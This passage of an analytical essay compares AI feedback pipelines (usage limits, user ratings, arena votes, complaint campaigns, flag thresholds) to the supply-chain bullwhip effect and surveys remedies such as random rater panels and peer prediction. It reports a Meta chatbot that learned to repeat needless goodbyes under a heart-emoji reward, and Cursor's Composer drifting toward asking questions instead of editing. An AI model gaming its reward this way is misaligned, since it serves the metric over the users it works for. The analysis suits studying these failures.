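| Usage counts to capacity and limits | Up to 3–5% of a provider's business (AI) | Yes, in a shortage (elsewhere) | 12 weeks or more for chips (elsewhere); much less for limits (inferred) | Limits: several times in one summer (AI) | Weak, as bills show use but not need (inferred) |
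| Ratings to reward model | Small on common topics (inferred); large on rare ones (AI) | Through shared tastes (AI) | Within an hour at Cursor (AI) | Up to every five hours at Cursor (AI); less often for most chatbots (inferred) | Yes, separate reward models and tests (AI) |
| Public votes to release decisions | Large in a close race (AI) | Perhaps, among a company's supporters (inferred) | Until at least 1,000 votes arrive (AI) | As votes arrive, while the model is on show (AI) | Partial, from new votes after release (AI) |
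| Complaints and cancellations to policy | Small without a campaign (inferred) | Yes, in the GPT-4o campaigns (AI) | Days (AI) | Irregularly (inferred) | Partial, from usage figures (AI) |
| Flag rates to safety thresholds | Small (inferred) | Yes, after news of monitoring (elsewhere) | Probably weeks (inferred) | Probably seldom (inferred) | Weak, as missed misuse is hard to sample (inferred) |

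The 3–5% is an outside estimate of Meta's share of Anthropic's business, and very few customers are that large.

**Capacity and limits** come closest to the loop model and seem the most likely to swing. The main danger is that customers react to the same shortage at the same time. Lee and colleagues' analysis of order batching shows how much timing matters. Suppose 100 customers each need one unit a day but take a week's supply on one day each week. The provider's load averages 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of about 24 units if customers choose their days at random and about 245 if they all choose the same day. OpenAI's early resets for Codex may have caused such bunching, though nobody has published what happened to the load.

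New capacity also takes a long time to arrive. *Deepbullwhip* gives lead times of 12 weeks or more for chip factories. It reports that the minimum amplification rises with the square of the delay for a firm that forecasts demand from a moving average of past orders. Lee and colleagues' shop forecast as well as possible, and its amplification stayed below a fixed limit however long the delay. An AI provider with a simple forecasting method could therefore have much higher amplification than that shop.

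During a shortage, a provider can tighten limits long before it can add chips. Tighter limits reduce token counts, so a planner who uses those counts will order too little capacity, while one who uses quota requests may order too much.

**Ratings** have better checks, but training can turn a slight pattern in them into a marked change in behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers users would give a heart emoji (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and tested three versions of the chatbot on real users.

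| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Training turned that twofold difference into a nearly fourfold rise in goodbyes, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The paper's summary says that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

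None of these users needed to be strategic, but their habits show how much weight an unusual user could have. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so someone who gave a heart to every answer would supply as many as a thousand average users who each sent the same number of messages. Unless the developer limits each person's contribution, that user would have far more influence than an average user.

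Han and colleagues also found that, across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores closely tracked the rate of hearts in live tests (a correlation of 0.95). They suggest using the scores to block releases that would please users less, but only alongside other checks. This condition is sensible because a model that predicted hearts perfectly would also give unnecessary goodbyes high scores. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to correct this.

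Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the training data are recent. Cursor reported a cycle of only 1.5 to 2 hours for its code-completion model. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. If Cursor still released versions at the same pace then, much of its feedback would concern a version it had already replaced.

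A check on ratings is less useful if it also depends on what users do. Cen and colleagues imagine a social network that notices people giving likes selectively and measures their scrolling speed instead. Once users find out, they can change how they scroll too.

**Public votes** feed a decision with only a few possible outcomes, such as which of several versions to release. A small distortion usually doesn't affect the decision, but it can when the race is close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two particular votes out of 57,477 changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena (since renamed Arena). MT-bench, a smaller test with expert raters, was much more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements.

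The researchers searched with hindsight for the most influential votes, so their finding doesn't mean that any two voters could have changed the winner. Rankings were most fragile where scores were close. If two models are nearly tied, releasing the wrong one may do little harm to users, but it can matter a good deal to the companies. The winner can change this way without bad intent from anyone.

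Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model's score counts. If a company tested the model anonymously before release, the score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to win human preference, according to an LMArena statement quoted in Willison (2025). The version that wins votes this way may not be the one the public receives.

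Some scores also stop improving because the site no longer collects votes on the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had quietly withdrawn 205 of 243 public models. Arena now says it lists all retired models publicly. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models built from millions of votes. This may be faster, but it isn't an independent check on the votes, because it will reproduce any bias they share.

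**Complaints** give influence to people who organise, as the #keep4o campaign did. They also tend to overstate opposition, because people protest against changes more readily than they praise them. A company that reverses a change may then hear from users who had come to like it. If it gives way each time, its policy can swing back and forth even though neither group has changed its mind.

**Flag rates** are the least understood pipeline, and no company seems to have published a rule that links them to its safety thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a general problem with such rules. When a decision-maker acts only if a prediction crosses a threshold, there may be no setting consistent with the data it produces.

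In an invented example, a company tightens its safeguards whenever software flags more than 2 conversations in 1,000, and loosens them otherwise. The software flags 3 in 1,000 under loose safeguards, but when the company tightens them, users become more guarded and the rate falls to 1 in 1,000. The company then keeps switching between the two, even if the true amount of misuse never changes. The fall in views of Wikipedia's terrorism articles makes it plausible that users would become more guarded.

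### Errors that never swing

In the loop model, users stop exaggerating once the limit is right, so the error can disappear. Other distortions stay the same whatever the developer decides. If users who need 100 units always report 30 more than they need, the developer's estimate settles at 130, and if the developer reacts more slowly, the estimate only takes longer to get there.

Ratings are prone to this kind of error. Users' liking for flattery probably contributed to the GPT-4o update, and such a liking doesn't turn into a dislike as soon as a model flatters slightly too much. Strategic behaviour can be just as persistent if it works. In Cen and colleagues' example, a user gets better recommendations by hiding her liking for some comedies, so she has no reason to stop.

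The usual measure of the bullwhip effect, the ratio of order variance to demand variance, can't detect a constant error. Suppose real needs over three months are 100, 110 and 90, and each report is 30 too high. Both series have the same variance, so the ratio is 1, which indicates no amplification. Li and Dörfler (2024), in *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts*, note that the usual measure doesn't depend explicitly on forecast errors and propose one that does. But their measure is still based on how far orders fluctuate, so a developer would still need to compare the average report with some independent evidence of need.

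Research on performative prediction explains why a stable result is poor evidence of a good one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which repeated retraining is sure to settle:

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures the curvature of the developer's loss around its best choice, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. In the earlier toy example, where outcomes moved by half as much as predictions, ε was 0.5 and γ/β was 1, so retraining settled.

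*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, and optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data that model itself produces. If users react only weakly, the two are close. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst possible model.

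A company's support for a rarely used language could follow the same mathematics. Suppose an effort of *e* costs the company e²/2 and earns it *e* times users' interest, which is always three-quarters of the company's latest effort. The company begins with an effort of 8, sees an interest of 6, and calculates that an effort of 6 would be best. Interest then falls to 4.5, so the company cuts its effort to 4.5, and so on towards zero, where it earns nothing. If it had kept its effort at 8, it would have earned 48 and spent 32 in every round. Each cut was the right response to accurate data, and effort fell without oscillating.

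Cursor saw a steady drift of this kind in its Composer model. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant "the incentive never reverses", so the share of answers with edits would have kept falling sharply. The reward formula caused this drift, not strategic users, and Cursor changed the formula after it noticed the decline through monitoring.

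## Designs that reduce distortion, and what they cost

Cursor could correct its reward formula because its own engineers had written it. A company can't control its users' motives, but it can change what users gain by giving misleading feedback, or rely on a signal that is harder to distort.

### Remedies from supply chains

Lee and colleagues proposed remedies for each cause of the bullwhip effect. Most were already in use at some companies for managing physical goods. The AI counterparts in this table are inferences from those cases.

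| Remedy | Example with goods | AI counterpart (inferred) | Distortion it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| See final demand | Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Apple asked resellers for sales data | Count completed work, not tokens | Padded use |
| Share supply information | Hewlett-Packard and Motorola shared schedules | Publish spare capacity; give notice of limits | Hoarding against an imagined shortage |
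| Shorten delays | Clothing makers produced at short notice | Approve quota requests in hours, not weeks | Forecasts that overshoot |
| Spread out orders | Procter & Gamble delivered by appointment | Renew allowances on different days | Bunched use |
| Keep prices stable | Procter & Gamble cut back discounts | Avoid temporary increases in limits | Stocking up |
| Limit revisions | Hewlett-Packard and Sun made forecasts binding in stages | Sell reserved capacity | Inflated and duplicate requests |

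**Completed work** would have been a better guide to demand than tokens at Amazon and Meta. A coding tool's provider might count the code changes that pass their tests and are still in use a month later. An agent left running for hours uses many tokens but produces few such changes. However, if a customer's limit depended on this count, its staff could inflate the count by splitting one change into ten.

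The provider would also need to see more of its customers' work. Lee and colleagues admit that they don't explain why a retailer should hand over sales data it considers private, though they suggest the companies could share the savings. AI customers have another reason to refuse, because a provider that knows how they use its model could build a competing product.

Sharing data may not be enough, because companies that forecast differently will still order differently. Some manufacturers therefore decide for themselves how much to send each shop. Lee and colleagues report that these arrangements commonly reduce stocks by up to 25%. An AI provider could similarly raise a customer's usage limit whenever the customer came close to it, without waiting for a request. But customers could then run pointless jobs to raise their limits, much as car dealers sold extra cars under turn-and-earn.

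Spreading out renewals has smaller drawbacks. In the earlier example of 100 customers who each take a week's supply on one day, spreading those days as evenly as possible would cut the standard deviation of the provider's daily load to about 3 units, compared with 24 if customers chose their days at random. OpenAI's early resets for all Codex users instead bunched renewals together.

A provider can approve requests within hours only if it keeps some computing power idle, so shorter delays are more expensive. It can also do little to shorten the months it takes to get new chips.

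Stable prices can be profitable. Procter & Gamble cut its list prices by 12% to 24% over three years and sharply reduced its promotions. In 1994 it reported its highest profit margins in 21 years, though other changes may have helped. Several grocery chains resisted the policy. A temporary increase in an AI provider's usage limits is much like a discount, and a provider that stops offering such increases loses a way to attract customers and use idle chips. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest selling customers a large quantity at a discount but delivering it in equal instalments.

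Limits on revisions come closest to solving the problem of inflated requests. Under one common contract, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the figure by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%, and the order then becomes binding. A buyer that starts at 100 units can end anywhere between 59.5 and 149.5. A buyer that needs 100 can still forecast as many as 168 and reduce the order to 100 in time, so the contract limits exaggeration but doesn't end it.

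A binding order also discourages duplicate orders, because the customer would have to pay for both. But it disadvantages customers who can't predict their needs. A start-up that suddenly needs three times its forecast would have to wait or buy elsewhere.

### Purchase limits

A limit on what each customer may buy directly restricts hoarding but can also encourage it. The best data come from the weeks before Britain's first Covid lockdown in March 2020. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2020) analysed the shopping of 17,093 households that scanned everything they bought. In the 30 product categories with the largest increases, purchases rose by an average of 44%. About 70% of the increase came from more frequent purchases, mainly because more households than usual bought the product at all. Few people bought extreme amounts.

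O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two units per shopping trip would have reduced the increase only from 44% to 34%, even if everyone had obeyed it. They based this on purchases made without a limit, so the figure leaves out any effect a limit would have had on people's fears.

In UT Austin News' *Consumers Aren't the Only Ones Who Need to Ration*, the management professor Edward Anderson argues that purchase limits can calm shoppers if production hasn't fallen. Shoppers who may buy only two dozen eggs see plenty more on the shelf, so they worry less and have less reason to hoard. In a real shortage, such as the petrol shortage of the 1970s, he thinks limits just make queues longer. The article is an opinion piece and offers no data.

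Experiments suggest that the level of the limit matters. *How Purchase Limits Can Backfire During Disaster Preparedness* (Hofer, 2026) summarises tests in which people imagined shopping for goods such as bottled water before a disaster. Higher limits led them to plan larger purchases because they treated the limit as a guide to how much to buy. Hofer therefore recommends limits close to what a household normally needs. This finding compares high limits with low ones, so it doesn't show that a limit is worse than no limit.

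Limits could free more capacity in AI services than in supermarkets, because AI use is much more concentrated. Among Ramp's customers, companies at the 99th percentile spend more than 600 times as much per employee as the median company. A cap that only the heaviest users reach could save a lot of computing power without affecting most people. But computing power may really be short at busy times, in which case Anderson's argument for reassurance doesn't apply. Users may also treat a visible weekly allowance as a target, as Hofer's shoppers did with the limits.

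### Choosing who gives feedback

Ratings need different remedies, because a developer usually can't check them against anything like a shop's sales. One option is to choose the raters instead of relying on whichever users choose to leave ratings. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, so that a small panel represents everyone the system affects.

Inviting a random sample of users to give feedback greatly weakens organised campaigns. If the 6,270 accounts that posted under #keep4o each belonged to a different ChatGPT user, a random sample of 10,000 from 500 million users would have only about a 12% chance of including any of them. Random invitations also reduce the bias from users who never rate anything, unless they decline the invitations too.

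But each panel member has far more influence than an ordinary user, so she has more reason to exaggerate if she cares about the result. Outsiders with no stake in the product have less reason to lie, but they may know less about what its users need and take less care.

Developers can detect careless raters with hidden check questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each rater on the research platform Prolific judged nine pairs of answers. For two of the pairs, a reward model had predicted the better answer with near certainty. Raters who did better on those two tended to do better work overall. Someone who clicks at random has a one-in-four chance of passing both checks, but with ten checks the chance falls below one in a thousand.

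Check questions are much less useful against strategic raters, who can answer the obvious questions honestly and lie about the rest. If a reward model supplies the answer key, raters who rightly disagree with it will look careless.

**Held-out comparisons** are judgements that a developer keeps out of training and uses only to test the trained model. They should come from people whose feedback was not used in training, because users who like flattery will also approve of a flattering model in the test.

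A similar method could measure how far customers inflate quota requests. Suppose a provider picks 50 of its 1,000 customers at random and grants their requests in full. If they asked for 200 units on average but use only 90, the provider can estimate that the others also need about 45% of what they requested. Customers must make their requests before they know who will be chosen. They must also pay for what they use, because otherwise they may waste the extra capacity. The drawback is that the 50 customers get capacity that others may need more.

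A cap on each account's influence would stop one enthusiast from outweighing a thousand ordinary users. In Meta's experiment, someone who gave every answer a heart could have had that much influence. A cap would also reduce the influence of heavy users who know the product well, and give manipulators a reason to open more accounts. Identity checks would make that harder but drive away people who value their privacy, so the developer would reduce misreporting but increase withholding.

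Slower updates weaken the feedback loop between users and the model and give a developer time to notice a sudden campaign to manipulate feedback. They also keep a bad model or a mistaken limit in place for longer, and they do nothing to correct a constant bias.

### Paying for truthful reports

Payments can make honest reporting profitable, most easily when reports can be checked later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* describes a system for tasks such as traffic reports, which a navigation app can check against road sensors. The app gives all users equal influence at first, then gives more to those whose reports prove accurate.

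The paper proves that users then have no reason to lie, and that the system's total error exceeds that of the most accurate user by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds only double this excess, so the average excess per round shrinks. The median has no such guarantee. If one driver is always right and two others usually make the same mistake, the median will keep following the two. However, the method requires checking users' reports against the truth, and a chatbot's developer has no sensor that measures whether a joke was funny.

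*Peer prediction* pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the truth. In one version, the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives her own answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. Answers are rewarded if they are more common than people predicted.

For example, suppose 40% of raters call a chatbot's answer too flattering, but the average prediction (a geometric mean) was that 25% would. Each of those raters scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If the average prediction for the opposite answer was 75%, the 60% of raters who gave it each score ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. The method relies on people who hold an opinion tending to think it more common than others do, so an honest rater expects her own answer to be more common than predicted.

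This reasoning holds only if the group is large and its members start with similar expectations. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score as a training reward for language models, cites a case with three respondents in which honesty is no longer the best strategy.

Tests with people have had mixed results. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. But the game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

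A related method did better in a trial by Karger and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,284 people to three payment schemes. One group earned more by accurately predicting the forecasts of a separate team of skilled forecasters. This group was about as accurate as a second group, whose pay depended on real outcomes, and more accurate than a third, which had no reward for accuracy. But the skilled team was separate, so participants had little chance to collude with it. An AI developer would need a similar group of trusted experts to use this method.

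Whether a peer-prediction scheme encourages honesty also depends on how scores are converted into pay. Many schemes make honesty the best way to earn a high average score, which is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. But if only the top third of raters get a bonus, a rater may prefer a risky strategy that lowers their average score but raises their chance of a very high one. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that no existing scheme prevents this without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does so for questions with two possible answers.

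*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends the idea to rankings. In simulations, ranking truthfully gave a better chance of reaching any given level of pay than the alternatives tested. Real rankings of ten kinds of sushi produced broadly similar results. But the paper assumed those rankings were honest and calculated what they would have earned, so the test doesn't show how people would behave if money depended on their answers.

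Peer prediction has worked well on language models, which researchers can prevent from coordinating. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. They trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model was about 60 times smaller.

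Evaluating models this way took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 for asking a model to judge the answers. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely unsolved, and human users could collude much more easily than the models in their experiments.

These payments also assume that raters care mainly about money. Someone who wants GPT-4o back will give up a few cents to say so. Auction-style schemes such as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism account for people's stake in the result by charging each participant for the loss her report causes others.

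Suppose three companies share a model. Short answers are worth $4 to one company and $3 to another, while long answers are worth $5 to the third. Short answers win by $7 to $5. Without the first company, long answers would have won by $5 to $3, so it pays the $2 difference. The second pays $1 by the same reasoning. If the third company falsely claimed $8, it would win but pay $7 for something worth $5 to it.

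The scheme fails if companies collude. If the first two each claim $6, either claim alone is enough to win, so neither company changes the result and both pay nothing. VCG also gives more influence to those who can afford to pay, which is a serious objection when the decision concerns a public chatbot's values.

The VCG mechanism is more suitable for dividing computing power among businesses, which already pay for computing power. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the mechanism to participants who can compare two allocations but can't put an exact value on either. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for ordinary ratings, so they developed a median-based method instead.

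### How much to tell users

Lee and colleagues recommend telling customers about supply, because people who lack information may hoard against a shortage that doesn't exist. An experiment suggests the benefit is modest. Dutta-Powell, Powell and Fung (2023), in *Moral appeals reduce simulated panic buying behaviour*, asked 2,002 Australians to imagine a new lockdown. Participants chose a product, stated how much they needed for two weeks, and then decided whether to buy more than that.

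| Message | Bought more than they needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 20% |
| Australia produces three times the food it consumes | About 17% (not a significant change) |
| Most people do the right thing; think of others | About 12% |
| Greedy buying leaves vulnerable people without | About 12% |

The message about supply made people less worried that products would run out, but it had no clear effect on what they bought. The purchases were imaginary and the bonus at stake was only 50 cents, so real shoppers might react differently.

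An AI company could tell its paying customers that most subscribers stay well below their limits, if that is true. That would be easier than calling them greedy, which would probably offend them. In Dutta-Powell and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of participants had little or no trust in others to shop responsibly, although about 80% bought no more than they needed. But in the experiments Hofer describes, messages about other people's restraint reduced stockpiling only if shoppers saw no purchase limit, and AI subscribers usually have a limit.

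Accurate information can also cause hoarding. The Chinese stores that could see the warehouse's stock ordered more often when it ran low. If a provider tried to prevent this by publishing its spare capacity only when it had plenty, customers would soon learn that a missing figure meant a shortage. Regular publication avoids this problem, but it will occasionally set off a rush for capacity.

Giving notice of a stricter limit involves a similar choice, because it lets people plan their work but also lets them use more before the change. If subscribers normally use 60% of a weekly allowance that expires, a week's notice lets them raise their use by at most two-thirds, which is tolerable. The rush could be much larger if use were unlimited until the deadline.

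Telling users how a company uses their signals is riskier. In Cen and colleagues' experiment with a music player, telling people in one sentence which signals counted changed how many songs they rated. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters may have less incentive to manipulate a rule they don't fully know, but warn that developers often can't guarantee that voters will stay ignorant of it, just as they can't rely on secrecy for computer security.

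Secrecy is also unfair to people whose work depends on the service, because they can't plan around a limit they don't understand or challenge a mistake in how the company applied it. Secrecy tends to favour manipulators, who can open several accounts and work out the rule by trial and error. Ordinary users have to guess, and even a wrong guess can lead them to distort their feedback.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the rule and keeping only the random choices secret. For example, it can announce that it surveys 1% of users each month and mixes check questions into the survey, without revealing in advance who will be chosen or which questions are checks. A manipulator who knows the rule still can't tell which account to use, and the company can draw a new sample if the list leaks. It can also safely publish rules that give people no reason to lie, such as taking the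 median of independent ratings. The exact weights in a reward formula are riskier to publish, because users can see from them which signal to exaggerate.

Some researchers have tried telling people that truthful answers will earn them more money, without explaining how. The review of belief elicitation calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings to charity, while those who had to donate gave 44%. Among people who were told that truthful answers would earn them more, the stated figure fell to 47%.

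The claim that honesty maximises pay may be false, however, because it holds only if the scheme's assumptions are met and other people are honest too. If a chatbot company made this false claim to millions of users, it would probably be found out, and they might then trust its other statements less.

### Manipulation or protest?

If thousands of users agree to give every answer a thumbs down until a company restores an old model, their ratings misrepresent the quality of the answers but express a sincere objection to the company's decision. Discarding the ratings protects the training data but may also suppress the protest.

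The argument for filtering out protesters' ratings is that it protects other users. A small organised group can outweigh many satisfied users who give no feedback. If the company trains on the protesters' ratings, the model may also get worse at tasks unrelated to the dispute.

The case against filtering is that users have few other ways to influence a company. Complaints are easy to ignore, and someone who depends on a service can't easily leave it. The company also decides what counts as manipulation, and it is often the target of the protest. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a developer could abuse its power to "correct" human feedback by removing opinions it finds inconvenient.

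Filters can change results even without a protest. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the removed judgements were never real preferences, which is a good reason not to train on them. But such a filter also affects whose views count, and it would miss disciplined campaigners, because they answer consistently.

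A better solution is to treat the protest as evidence about the policy, not the answers. The company could leave coordinated ratings out of the reward model, count them as complaints, and publish how many it removed and why. It shouldn't count ratings from fake accounts as complaints, since they misrepresent how many people object. Telling real protesters from fake accounts requires judgement, so an outside auditor should be able to examine the discarded ratings. An audit would cost money and expose some user data to another organisation, but without one, users would have to trust the company to say who was protesting and who was cheating.
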